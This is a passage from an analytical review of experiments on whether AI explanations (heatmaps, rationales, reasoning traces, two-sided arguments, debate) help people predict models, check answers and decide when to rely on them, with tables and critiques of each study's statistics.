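Only the two figures in bold are statistically significant. With 20 comparisons, one such result would be likely by chance even if no explanation worked. But the margins of error are about 8 to 13 points, so the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

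Some of the failures are easy to understand. The model classified "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, and students had to predict its answer after "bittersweet" became "teary" and a few other words changed. The Anchor explanation was that the word "bittersweet" almost guaranteed a positive answer. This could be accurate, but it covers only reviews that contain the word, and the students needed to know what the model would do without it.

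Students also rated how well each explanation showed why the model gave its answer. The combined explanations were among the highest rated, although they produced no clear improvement. For film reviews, a one-point higher rating was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points, so the ratings did not reliably indicate which explanations worked.

### Knowing where to look

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) reports a much larger experiment, with 1,150 people and models that classify images. Each person saw only one kind of explanation, whereas Hase and Bansal's students saw the same examples first without explanations and then with them, so they may have improved just through practice.

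In each of three sessions, people studied five images with the model's answers and a heatmap of the areas that influenced it. They then predicted its answers to seven new images without heatmaps, so they had to have learned something general about the model. A control group saw heatmaps that had nothing to do with the model. These are some of the average scores over the three sessions:

| What people saw while learning | Huskies and wolves | Two families of leaves | Two species of fox |
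|---|---|---|---|
| No heatmap | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Unrelated heatmap | 58.6% | 76.7% | 56.1% |
| Grad-CAM heatmap | 82.5% | 82.6% | 53.7% |
| Saliency heatmap | 65.6% | 84.8% | 60.0% |

The model distinguished huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. On these images, Grad-CAM, which highlights broad regions, raised people's accuracy by about 21 points, while Saliency, which marks individual pixels, helped little. Saliency was the best of the six methods on the leaves. None of the six helped with the foxes, which the model often confused.

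Colin and colleagues suggest that heatmaps show people where to look but not what to look for. If a heatmap highlights snow, people can guess the model's rule at once. If it highlights a fox's ears, the model could be using their shape, size or colour, and both species have ears. Heatmaps were less useful when the highlighted areas of the two classes looked more alike, which supports this explanation. However, the comparison covers only three sets of images, and the fox images may have differed from the other two sets in some other way.

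The researchers also scored each method on a deletion test of faithfulness. The scores did not predict which methods would help, and some of the highest-scoring methods were among the least useful for the dogs and leaves. A developer who chose a heatmap by its deletion score could easily have chosen the wrong one for these users. The unrelated heatmaps gave no clear benefit on any of the three tasks, however, so the results do not show that people could have learned just as well from false information.

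### Learning from a language model's own account

A language model can state its reasons in words, which should make it easier to know what to look for. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) tested this with GPT-4 and 28 volunteers. The volunteers saw GPT-4's answer to a yes-or-no question and predicted its answer to a related one. They then predicted again after seeing its reasoning trace or post-hoc explanation.

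After reading the explanations, participants were much more confident but hardly more accurate. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, while their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 14 more correct predictions out of 700. The accuracy gain is small enough to be chance. It could also come from a second look at the question, since no group answered twice without an explanation.

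AI models that did the same task gained far more, about 30 points for a weaker model and 15 for a stronger one. Studies that use AI predictors, including the 18-model study by Mayne and colleagues, may therefore greatly overstate what people learn from the same text.

The volunteers' notes suggest that an explanation helped most when it stated a rule that also covered the new question. One explanation mentioned that American schools provide free or cheaper lunches to eligible students, and a volunteer used this to predict the model's answer to a follow-up about how many students are guaranteed lunch. Another explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs. The comparison persuaded a volunteer that the model would call police work dangerous, so the volunteer changed a correct prediction to a wrong one.

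### Following a reasoning trace

In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) asked whether people can tell which steps in a reasoning trace led to which others. They used traces that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 wrote while solving simple arithmetic problems, and treated each sentence as a step.

To find the real connections, they removed one earlier step, kept all the others, and had the model write the next step again:

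step c influences step t if the model writes a different step t when step c is missing

The researchers turned off the randomness in the model's output, so that only the missing step could cause a change. Another language model rated the similarity of the old and new sentences from 0 to 10. A score of 2 or less counted as a change, and 8 or more as no change. They left out the cases in between.

Participants saw the trace up to a target step and chose, from four earlier steps, the one that influenced it. They also saw how the target step would have begun without the correct earlier step. In one question, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the target step is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The right answer is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without that sentence, the model starts planning what to find first. The option that seems the obvious choice restates the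 problem, including the length of each sprint.

The 80 participants all had university degrees, and each answered the same 50 questions. Their average accuracy was 29.0%, compared with 25% for random guessing, and the best score was 48%. People who took longer over a question did no better on it, and neither a scientific background nor familiarity with reasoning traces made a significant difference to accuracy.

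On half of the questions, at least 50% of participants chose the same step, but that step was the right one only about 40% of the time. Participants were also right much more often on DeepSeek-R1's traces (37.8%) than on Qwen-3's (20.9%). The Qwen-3 figure is below chance, which suggests that people were not just guessing. They seem to have looked for steps that contained relevant facts, but the influential step was often of another kind.

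The sprint question also shows why the test is hard. The length of each sprint appears in both the original problem and the trace, so the model can still find it after one mention is removed. Similarly, in deletion tests on a review that calls a film "boring and dull", removing one adjective leaves the other. A step that supplies a fact may therefore seem to have no influence, while a phrase such as "let me break this down" can change the wording of the next sentence without affecting the final answer. The models solved all of these problems correctly, but the test did not measure which steps they needed.

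The results are therefore good evidence that people cannot tell from a trace how one sentence led to another. They are weaker evidence about whether people can identify the steps that mattered to the answer. They also do not show that traces are useless for checking arithmetic, because a reader can confirm that 20% of 20 is 4 without knowing why the model wrote it.

### A transparent model and its mistakes

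A developer could avoid the problem of unfaithful explanations by showing people the whole model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, did this in four experiments with 3,800 people. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model simple enough to fit on the screen:

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

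One group saw this formula and another saw only its predictions. Two other groups had a model that used eight facts about each apartment, and again only one of them saw the formula. Everyone saw all eight facts, and the models' rounded predictions were the same for almost all of the apartments, so the groups differed mainly in what they saw of the model. In the first experiment, participants guessed what the model would predict for each apartment, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves.

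People who saw the short formula were the best at predicting the model's estimates. But on ordinary apartments, their own estimates followed the model no more closely than those of people who had the eight-fact model without its formula. Participants would have done better on average by copying the model.

People who saw the eight-fact formula were worse at predicting the model than the other three groups, including the group that saw no formula. The formula was completely accurate but too much to take in.

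The researchers also included an invented apartment with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The short formula gives it a very high price:

$1,050,000 + $726,000 − $260,000 = $1,516,000

Both models' predictions rounded to $1.5 million. The apartment was invented, so it had no sale price, but there is good reason to think the predictions were far too high. A real one-bedroom apartment with two bathrooms had sold for $649,000, while the short formula predicted $1.19 million. Anyone shown the formula could also see that it added $1,050,000 for the bathrooms alone.

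People who saw a formula corrected the prediction less than people who did not. The table shows how this result changed over the four experiments.

| Experiment | Participants | Setting | People who saw a formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | Corrected the model less (p = 0.003) |
| 2 | 750 | Prices cut to a tenth | Corrected the model less (p < 0.001) |
| 3 | 1,000 | People estimated every price before seeing the model | No significant difference (p = 0.85) |
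| 4, no warning | About 400 | No guessing of the model's prediction | Corrected the model less (p < 0.001) |
| 4, with a warning | About 400 | A message that the apartment was unusual | No significant difference (p = 0.996) |

The effect was consistent but not large. The published statistics imply that in the first experiment, the estimates of people who saw a formula were about $37,000 closer to the mistaken prediction of $1.5 million. Individual estimates varied much more, with a standard deviation of about $200,000. In the second experiment, the difference was about $7,000 on a prediction of $150,000. For the real apartment with two bathrooms, people's estimates differed from the model's by similar amounts with and without a formula.

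Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that information overload kept people from noticing that the apartment was strange, because they were busy with the numbers in the formula. This explanation fits the third experiment, in which people had looked at each apartment before the model appeared, and the fourth, in which a warning drew their attention to the odd combination of rooms.

The researchers also considered anchoring, the tendency of an earlier number to pull later estimates towards it. People who knew the formula could predict the model's high price accurately, and then had that high number in front of them when they made their own estimate. Anchoring may have contributed to the effect in the first two experiments, but it cannot fully explain it, because the effect returned in the fourth, where nobody had to guess the model's prediction.

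"Overload" may be too strong a word for what happened there, since the fourth experiment used only the short formula, which has three numbers. Perhaps seeing how the price was calculated made it seem justified, which a warning could also have countered. The evidence that the warning removed the effect is less certain for a second invented apartment, which had three bathrooms in 350 square feet. The difference there was in the same direction as before but was not significant (p = 0.10).

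Whatever the cause, the experiments show that predicting what a model will do and noticing when it is wrong are separate abilities, though people tend to treat them as one. The short formula was a perfectly faithful explanation, and people understood it well enough to predict the model's output. They were still worse at noticing its mistakes, because that depended on paying attention to the apartment.

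### Whether a rationale contains anything new

Other experiments test only whether a rationale helps people answer the question themselves, which it can do by telling them something they did not know. Sun, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales*, checked how often human-written rationales add such information. They compared two datasets, CoS-E and ECQA, in which people had explained the answers to the same common-sense questions.

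One CoS-E rationale explains that a basketball with a hole in it would not be full of air because air cannot stay in an object with a hole. Most CoS-E rationales are less informative. Asked where to find a cheap book, one writer wrote only "discount shop retail shop", and another rationale reads "This word is most relevant". The ECQA writers followed a more careful procedure and also explained why the other options were wrong.

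The paper's summary states that 88% of ECQA rationales gave people additional background information, and only 7% of CoS-E rationales did. The figures varied with the method:

| Test | ECQA | CoS-E |
|---|---|---|
| Raters compared the two datasets' rationales and judged that this one added background knowledge | 85.8% | 30.0% |
| Raters preferred the rationale to a plain restatement of the question and answer | 73% | 3% |

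In another comparison, raters saw the human-written rationales next to ones by T5, an early language model from Google, and judged the T5 rationales less informative. On the same 120 questions, the share of human-written ECQA rationales that they credited with background knowledge fell to about 63%, while the share for CoS-E rose to about 46%. A rationale seems to look more informative next to a bad one. ECQA came out ahead every time, but the exact percentages deserve little weight.

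All of these figures are raters' judgements, and nobody measured whether the raters learned anything. A rationale could also help a reader answer correctly without teaching them anything, because it may give away the answer. People shown the rationale and answer options without the question could pick the right answer for 78% of the ECQA rationales and 43% of the CoS-E ones. Counting right answers would therefore not show whether readers had learned from a rationale or only copied the answer from it.

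### Answering before and after reading a rationale

In *Are Machine Rationales (Not) Useful to Humans?*, Joshi, Liu and colleagues (2023) directly measured how rationales affect people's answers. Participants answered a question, read a rationale that a language model had written for its own answer, and answered again. Five people judged each rationale, and the researchers used the majority's answers.

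Let y be the right answer, h the reader's first answer, and r the reader's answer after seeing the rationale. Each rationale then falls into one of three categories:

| Category | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Useful | h ≠ y and r = y | Could Al Capone have read works from the Harlem Renaissance? (Yes.) The rationale dates the movement to the late 1600s and Capone's birth to 1888. |
| Not useful | r ≠ y | Does the rapper 50 Cent get along with Jeffrey Atkins? (No.) The rationale mentions that they recorded together and that Atkins is known as a good friend. |
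| Unsure | h = y and r = y | Do gorillas fight with panda bears? (No.) The rationale points out that gorillas come from Africa and pandas from China. |

The first example is useful by this definition even though it is false. It gives the wrong date for the Harlem Renaissance, a movement of the early twentieth century, but that date still leads to the right answer because it also puts the movement before the end of Capone's life. A reader who remembered the date would be worse informed than before.

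The researchers used StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that each require several facts, and OBQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions. The rationales came from GPT-3 and two sizes of T5.

| Category | StrategyQA | OBQA |
|---|---|---|
| Useful | 17.8% | 15.3% |
| Not useful | 35.0% | 54.9% |
| Unsure | 47.2% | 29.9% |

The share of useful rationales is low partly because a rationale cannot count as useful, however good it is, if readers already know the answer. When readers first got a StrategyQA question wrong, they answered correctly after seeing the rationale at least a third of the time. Some of those corrections may have been luck, because anyone who changes a wrong answer to a yes-or-no question ends up right.

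Whether the model answered correctly was almost unrelated to the category of its rationale. The association, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect), was about 0.04 for StrategyQA and 0.02 for OBQA. GPT-3 had the best rationales, although larger models did not always answer more accurately. On StrategyQA, GPT-3 was right 60% of the time and the smaller T5 model 67%, yet 26% of GPT-3's rationales were "not useful", compared with 44% of the T5 model's. Similarity to human-written rationales predicted a rationale's category no better than correctness did.

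### Misled readers and unhelped readers

The category "not useful" combines readers whom the rationale didn't help with readers whom it misled. The first group answered wrongly both before and after seeing the rationale, while the second group changed from a right answer to a wrong one.

| | Right after reading | Wrong after reading |
|---|---|---|
| Right before reading | Unsure | Not useful (misled) |
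| Wrong before reading | Useful | Not useful (not helped) |

Utility in this report's sense is therefore the share of useful rationales minus the share that misled people:

utility = useful − misled

The three published categories do not give the second number. On StrategyQA, it could be anything from 0% to 35.0%, so the rationales could have raised accuracy by up to 17.8 points or lowered it by up to 17.2. On OBQA, the effect could be anywhere from a gain of 15.3 points to a loss of 39.6. The true effects are probably between these extremes, but the categories alone do not show whether the rationales helped people or hurt them.

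A four-way classification would solve this without more data, since the researchers already had both answers from every reader. A control group that answered twice without seeing a rationale would also show how many people change their answers anyway.

### Using the rationale on a new question

Joshi and colleagues also tested whether readers could apply a rationale to other questions. They used GPT-3 to write three kinds of new question, and people checked the results:

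- **Rephrased questions** ask the same thing in other words. "Was Iggy Pop named after his father?" becomes "Was Iggy Pop's name derived from his father?"
- **Counterfactual questions** need the same facts but have the opposite answer. One original question is whether the Moscow Kremlin would fit inside Disneyland, and the rationale gives their areas as 68 and 85 acres. The new question is whether the Kremlin is bigger.
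- **Similar-reasoning questions** use part of the same reasoning for a different question. A rationale about the harm that fruits rich in vitamin C can do also helps to answer whether oranges can be bad for health.

People answered each new question before and after seeing the rationale for the original question. Rationales from the "useful" category improved their answers. Those from the "not useful" category often made their answers worse, so at least some of them misled people.

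Readers did about as well with "unsure" rationales as with "useful" ones, or better, on rephrased and counterfactual questions, but less well on questions that needed similar reasoning. Many "unsure" rationales may therefore have contained good information that readers already knew. Counting only "useful" rationales would miss this.

Human tests like these are expensive, so the researchers built an automatic score called GEN-U, in which small language models take the place of the reader. One answers the new questions without the rationale and another answers them with it. Each question receives a score:

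- −1 if the answer with the rationale is wrong
- 0 if the answers with and without the rationale are both right
- +1 if the answer is right only with the rationale

A rationale's GEN-U is the most common of these scores. For example, if its five new questions score +1, +1, 0, +1 and −1, its GEN-U is +1. Like the human categories, GEN-U does not distinguish between a reader the rationale misled and a reader it didn't help, because both receive −1.

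Its association with human utility was 0.23. This is much higher than the figure of about 0.04 for the model's accuracy, but still low. The researchers then trained the smaller T5 model to write rationales with higher GEN-U scores and repeated the human test on StrategyQA:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Useful | 15.1% | 17.0% |
| Not useful | 44.1% | 40.2% |
| Unsure | 40.8% | 42.8% |
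| Model's own accuracy | 67.0% | 65.1% |

With roughly 460 test questions, this amounts to about nine more useful rationales and 18 fewer that were not useful. The model also gave about nine fewer correct answers. The gains are too small to show that the method would work elsewhere.

GPT-3 and T5 are far weaker than current models, so these percentages are a poor guide to how useful rationales are now. A newer model would probably make fewer mistakes like the wrong date for the Harlem Renaissance. It might also write a more convincing rationale when its answer is wrong, which could mislead more people. Hong and Roth used StrategyQA with GPT-4, but they asked people to predict the model's answers rather than find the right ones, so their results do not settle how well newer models' rationales help people answer correctly.

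### What remains when the explanation is gone

In the tests by Joshi and colleagues, readers could still see the rationale while they answered the new questions, so they may have understood it or just looked up the fact they needed. Colin and colleagues removed the heatmaps before each test, so their results are better evidence of learning, but they tested people only minutes later.

For students, the important question is often how well they do later without help. *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (2026) reviews research on this in mathematics and describes mixed results. Explanations and feedback from language models can improve later problem-solving when a teaching platform controls how students receive them. Open-ended access can make it worse, because students may ask for the answer and put less effort into the problem, so an explanation that helps with the current exercise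 could lower a student's score on a later exam.

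## Experiments on accepting or rejecting the AI's answer

Other experiments test whether explanations help people decide when to act on an AI's answer. A useful explanation should make them accept more of the right answers, fewer of the wrong ones, or both.

### Explanations that raise acceptance of every answer

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that in earlier studies that had found benefits from explanations, the AI was more accurate than the people, who could therefore improve simply by following it more often. They instead chose questions on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. Some participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive or negative, with help from an AI that was right 84% of the time. Others answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, with help from an AI that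 was right 65% of the time. About 100 people took part in each condition.

The comparison group saw the AI's answer and its confidence as a percentage. Other groups also saw an explanation, which was highlighted words or phrases for the reviews and a sentence or two of argument for the LSAT questions. A researcher had adapted these arguments from a preparation book or written them in the same style.

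On the beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time unaided, 89% when they saw the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% with highlights for the AI's answer. No explanation significantly improved accuracy on any of the three tasks. On the beer reviews and the LSAT questions, explaining the AI's answer helped people when the AI was right and hurt them when it was wrong, and the two effects nearly cancelled out.

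The book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about a book review, people who saw an explanation were about 5 points more accurate than people who saw only the AI's confidence. Most people could judge these reviews correctly by themselves, and they learned after each one whether they had been right. Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants noticed the AI's obvious mistakes and came to rely on it less.

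The explanations may also have added little because participants could already see the AI's confidence. In each set of 50 reviews, the AI was wrong about 7 of the 25 it was less confident about and 1 of the other 25, so anyone who paid attention to the confidence figure knew roughly where the mistakes were. The explanations might have seemed more useful if participants had seen them with the answer but no confidence figure, although the reanalysis by Guo and colleagues suggests that there was little room for improvement on these reviews anyway.

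In one version of the experiment, a researcher replaced the AI's highlights with a short, convincing phrase for each side. On the beer reviews, 53% of people called these explanations useful, compared with 38% for the AI's own, but their decisions were not significantly more accurate.

Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, found much the same with prose explanations. Their 320 participants saw a table of facts about a person and predicted either whether the person earned more than a certain amount or whether the person, a student, would pass a class. Everyone also saw a prediction by GPT-4o, which was right roughly 70% of the time. Three-quarters also saw an explanation that GPT-4o had written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

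Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.44), although the researchers had predicted that more persuasive explanations would make people follow the AI more and decide less accurately. People followed the AI more often with a neutral explanation than with none (p = 0.03), but making the explanation more persuasive did not increase this further, perhaps because the exaggerated language put people off. In an exploratory analysis, reliance rose at least as much when the AI was wrong as when it was right.

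Explanations could add little in this task. If a student studies for five to ten hours a week and has never failed a class, GPT-4o can cite those facts as reasons to expect a pass. But the reader has already seen them in the table and cannot check whether the student passed.

### Exam problems with half the answers wrong

Palod and colleagues used problems from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges. They recruited people who had finished high school, so that participants could follow an explanation but would rarely solve the problem themselves. Each person judged eight answers by DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement. There were five groups of 25 people.

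One group saw only the answers, and two others also saw R1's reasoning trace or a summary of it. The last two groups saw explanations that a different model, DeepSeek V3, had written afterwards. A one-sided explanation argued that the answer was right, while a two-sided one gave arguments for and against it. Subtracting one acceptance rate from the other gives the discrimination for each group:

| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discrimination |
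|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points |
| Answer and trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points |
| Answer and summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points |
| Answer and one-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points |
| Answer and two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points |

The paper's abstract describes traces and one-sided explanations as "persuasive but not informative" and calls the two-sided explanation the only one that genuinely helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. The table does not support this. Traces raised acceptance of right answers by 14.6 points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged, so people distinguished the two as well with traces as with two-sided explanations. Even one-sided explanations raised acceptance much more for right answers (13.6 points) than for wrong ones (3.8 points).

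The paper also states that only the two-sided explanations led people both to accept more right answers and to reject more wrong ones, but the summaries did too, by smaller margins. The two-sided explanations differ in that people who saw them accepted the fewest wrong answers.

Even these comparisons are uncertain because the groups were so small, with each acceptance rate based on about 100 judgements. Discrimination was 14.8 points higher with traces than with the answer alone, but that difference would have a margin of error of about 19 points if every judgement were independent. The study therefore cannot show which format is best, or rule out that none of them helped.

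### What a helpful rating predicted

After each judgement, participants said whether the explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They rated one-sided explanations highest and traces lowest, even though the trace was the only one of these texts that R1 had written while working out the answer. A different model wrote the one-sided explanations.

The paper's percentages also make it possible to work out how often people accepted answers after each kind of rating:

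| Explanation | Rated helpful | Right and wrong answers accepted when rated helpful | Right and wrong answers accepted when rated unhelpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace | 56.5% | 89% and 84% | 53% and 22% |
| Summary of the trace | 64.0% | 83% and 71% | 32% and 18% |
| One-sided | 83.0% | 79% and 60% | 50% and 50% |
| Two-sided | 72.4% | 73% and 45% | 52% and 50% |

When people found a trace helpful, they accepted nearly every answer, right or wrong, and 55.8% of their judgements were correct. When they found a trace unhelpful, they rejected most of the wrong answers, and 66.7% of their judgements were correct. A helpful rating for a trace was therefore a better sign that someone had accepted the answer than that they had judged it correctly. With two-sided explanations, people judged more accurately after a helpful rating (64.0% correct) than after an unhelpful one (50.9%).

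The ratings may not have caused any of this. People gave them after judging the answer, so someone who decided that R1 was wrong might have marked its trace down for that reason. Some groups are also very small, with only about 34 one-sided explanations rated unhelpful, for example.

### Whether the reader can check the content

Fok and Weld argued that explanations help mainly when people can use them to verify the answer. Fact-checking is a good way to test this, because researchers can give people the sources as well as an explanation.

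Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, asked 80 crowdworkers to judge claims that other people had written to be misleading. Half of the claims were false. One group saw ten Wikipedia paragraphs picked out by a search system, a second saw ChatGPT's verdict with a short explanation, and a third saw both. A fourth saw ChatGPT's arguments for and against the claim, without a verdict. ChatGPT's verdicts were right 78% of the time.

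| What people saw | Accuracy when ChatGPT was right | Accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia paragraphs | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's verdict and explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Paragraphs, verdict and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |

Overall, people were right 74% of the time with ChatGPT's explanation and 73% with the paragraphs, and they took one minute per claim with the explanation instead of two and a half. But when ChatGPT was wrong, people who saw its explanation did worse than if they had guessed at random. Nobody saw the verdict without the explanation, so the study cannot show how much of this effect came from the verdict.

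Some people did catch ChatGPT's mistakes, most often because it contradicted itself. One true claim was that the American judge Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York. ChatGPT called the claim false but then gave places of death and burial that matched it, so a reader could catch the mistake without knowing anything about Hughes.

Giving people the paragraphs as well as the explanation did not help much. They spent 2.7 minutes on each claim, so they seem to have read the extra text, but when ChatGPT was wrong they were right only 43% of the time, compared with 54% for people given the paragraphs alone. With 16 people in each group, this difference could be chance. Another possible explanation is that a verdict influences how people read the evidence.

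Sources had a clearer benefit in a larger experiment with 308 people, reported in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025). Participants answered difficult factual questions with help from a fictional assistant called Theta. Its answers could be right or wrong, and came with or without an explanation and with or without source links.

Explanations made people rely more on the AI's answers, whether right or wrong. Sources made people rely more on right answers, though by less than explanations did, and less on wrong ones. Explanations and sources both made people less likely to want to ask a follow-up question, which could be a disadvantage in real use if the answer is wrong.

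Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions. People relied on the answers with these explanations less than on wrong answers with a consistent explanation or no explanation. However, the researchers had not added the contradictions themselves, so the three questions may have differed from the others in other ways.

### Logic questions and visual puzzles

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) found the clearest benefit from explanations in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in Human-AI Collaboration*. They gave 80 people ten LSAT questions each, with answers from ChatGPT-5, and chose the questions so that the AI was right on six of the ten. In the table, people "corrected" a wrong answer if they rejected it and found the right one.

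| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers corrected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and a probability for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer and an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and ChatGPT-5's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

People given ChatGPT-5's explanations accepted more right answers and corrected more wrong ones than any other group. They were also the only group to beat the AI's own accuracy of 60%, and every other group averaged below it. The paper gives identical test statistics for accuracy and for the correction of wrong answers, so at least one set is probably wrong, but the gap in accuracy is large.

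Cohen and colleagues found no such benefit on visual puzzles, in which people work out the missing panel in a pattern of shapes. Accuracy was 24.6% for people alone and between 53.5% and 60.5% for the groups with an AI's answer. Adding an explanation, a heatmap or probabilities made no significant difference. These groups saw different puzzles and received answers from different models, which makes them harder to compare.

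In a separate study, 27 people solved visual puzzles in three stages. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the AI's answer, then stayed about the same (48.8%) when they saw its explanation. Their confidence hardly changed after the answer, but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5 after the explanation.

An earlier version of the paper made this "persuasion paradox" its main theme and reported that explanations did worse than probabilities on the visual puzzles. The current version, subtitled "Different Strategies for Different Tasks", reports that the difference was not significant. The LSAT accuracy figures are the same in both versions.

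The earlier version suggested that people find it hard to turn a verbal description back into a visual pattern. An LSAT question is already in words, so a reader can compare each step of the explanation with the text. This fits the idea that explanations help when people can check them, but the researchers did not test that idea directly.

Another possible reason is that the researchers asked ChatGPT-5 to comment on every answer option, not just the one it chose, and showed people its text unedited. Even when it chose the wrong option, its comments on the others could have helped a reader find the right one. The experiment cannot separate this effect from the effect of having a question in words. It also does not show that an ordinary explanation, which defends only the AI's own answer, would have worked as well.

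### The format people prefer and the errors they find

Even when people can check a trace, its layout may affect how easily they find errors. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) compared six formats in a study of 50 people. GPT-5 wrote all the texts, and the researchers planted a single error in some of them. Participants looked for errors and later chose their favourite format.

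| Format | Chosen as favourite | False alarms in correct texts | Planted errors located |
|---|---|---|---|
| A plan, then the steps | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| Plain step-by-step trace | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| A series of smaller problems | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% |
| A general template, then its use | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% |
| Direct answer | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% |
| The majority answer from several traces | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% |

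The most popular format began with a plan, but people who used it located little more than half of the errors. People who used a plain trace located nearly all of them and raised the fewest false alarms. A plan may look organised without making the steps easier to check.

Lim and colleagues describe this as a mismatch between what people prefer and what helps them, but the evidence is mixed. The series of smaller problems was as popular as the plain trace and nearly as good for locating errors. When asked which format made errors easiest to detect, more people chose the plain trace than any other, so they had some idea of what worked.

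The differences in false alarms are also weaker evidence than they seem. Each person judged each format only once in this task, so each false-alarm rate comes from roughly 25 judgements, and the gap between 7.7% and 20.8% could be three extra false alarms. The errors were not fully comparable across formats either, because the researchers planted them in only two of the six formats on one set of factual questions.

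### Whether the explanation argues both sides

A one-sided explanation gives the reader no direct reason to reject the answer. In the fact-checking study by Si and colleagues, when ChatGPT's verdict was wrong, people who saw arguments for both sides did better than people who saw ChatGPT's explanation of its verdict. They did worse when the verdict was right.

Every claim was either true or false, so the accuracy figures also show how often people agreed with ChatGPT's verdict. With one-sided explanations, people agreed with 87% of its right verdicts and 65% of its wrong ones, a difference of 22 points. With arguments for both sides, the figures were 73% and 44%, a difference of 29 points. Palod and colleagues found a similar increase in this difference, from 16.0 to 20.8 points. In both studies, people accepted fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones.

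Participants most often said that they had compared the strength of the two arguments. This method can fail when a model argues well for something false. One false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in all-time wins. ChatGPT wrote that he was third in its argument for the claim and fifth in its argument against it. Both arguments cited Wikipedia, and nothing in them showed which was right.

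In about a quarter of cases, both arguments reached the same conclusion, which gave people an easier clue. ChatGPT sometimes argued for the truth even when asked to argue against it. This clue would disappear with a model that could argue well for either side.

Two-sided highlighting was less successful than two-sided prose. Bansal and colleagues highlighted the evidence for a positive and a negative verdict in different colours, and found that accuracy was not significantly different from when they highlighted only one side. Readers could already see these words in the review, so highlighting them added no new argument.

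In a debate, each side can also reply to the other. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argue for opposite answers about little-known scientific developments. About half of the human judges began with a mistaken belief about the topic. The debate group's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). With a single AI adviser that argued for one of the two answers, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, not a significant change. However, the debate group started ten points lower, so it had more room to improve.

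Carro and colleagues also state that the benefit extended to related questions the debate had not covered. Accuracy on those questions rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the p-value was 1.0, so the result is no real evidence that the benefit extended to them.

Debate also seems less likely than one-sided advice to lead people away from a correct answer. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) compared the two on claims about COVID-19. Among people with mainstream views, 22.9% of judgements changed from right to wrong after one-sided advice, compared with 8.6% after a debate. The adviser argued for the wrong answer half the time, so people had good reason to be careful, but they could not tell from its arguments when it was wrong.

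Hearing both sides does not protect people from manipulation, though. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), people judged debates about short fictional mysteries. In some debates, one debater used an argument that exploited a common cognitive bias. Participants who explained their decision in writing sided with that debater in 121 of 196 cases, or 62%. The kind of evidence they said they relied on did not protect them.

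Two-sided arguments may even be harmful if the reader already knows the answer. Palta and colleagues found that on common-sense questions, arguments for and against an answer made people worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. The study by Palod and colleagues shows a similar pattern when its participants are grouped by how well they said they knew the problem:

| What people said before seeing the AI's answer | Accuracy with the answer only | Accuracy with a two-sided explanation |
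|---|---|---|
| "I know the answer immediately" | 80.0% | 61.5% |
| "I might be able to solve it given more time" | 47.4% | 64.0% |
| "I cannot solve this" | 46.7% | 56.7% |

These subgroups are even smaller, so the exact figures are unreliable, but the pattern makes sense. A counterargument can prompt people with no opinion to look more closely, but it can also make people who are already right doubt themselves.

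### How often the AI is wrong

The best kind of explanation also depends on the AI's accuracy. Let p be the share of the AI's answers that are right. When people only have to accept or reject each answer, their accuracy is:

accuracy = p × share of right answers accepted + (1 − p) × share of wrong answers rejected

Palod and colleagues set p at 0.5, so catching a wrong answer counted as much as accepting a right one. Few people would keep using an AI that was wrong half the time. If people accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates with a better or worse AI, their accuracy would be:

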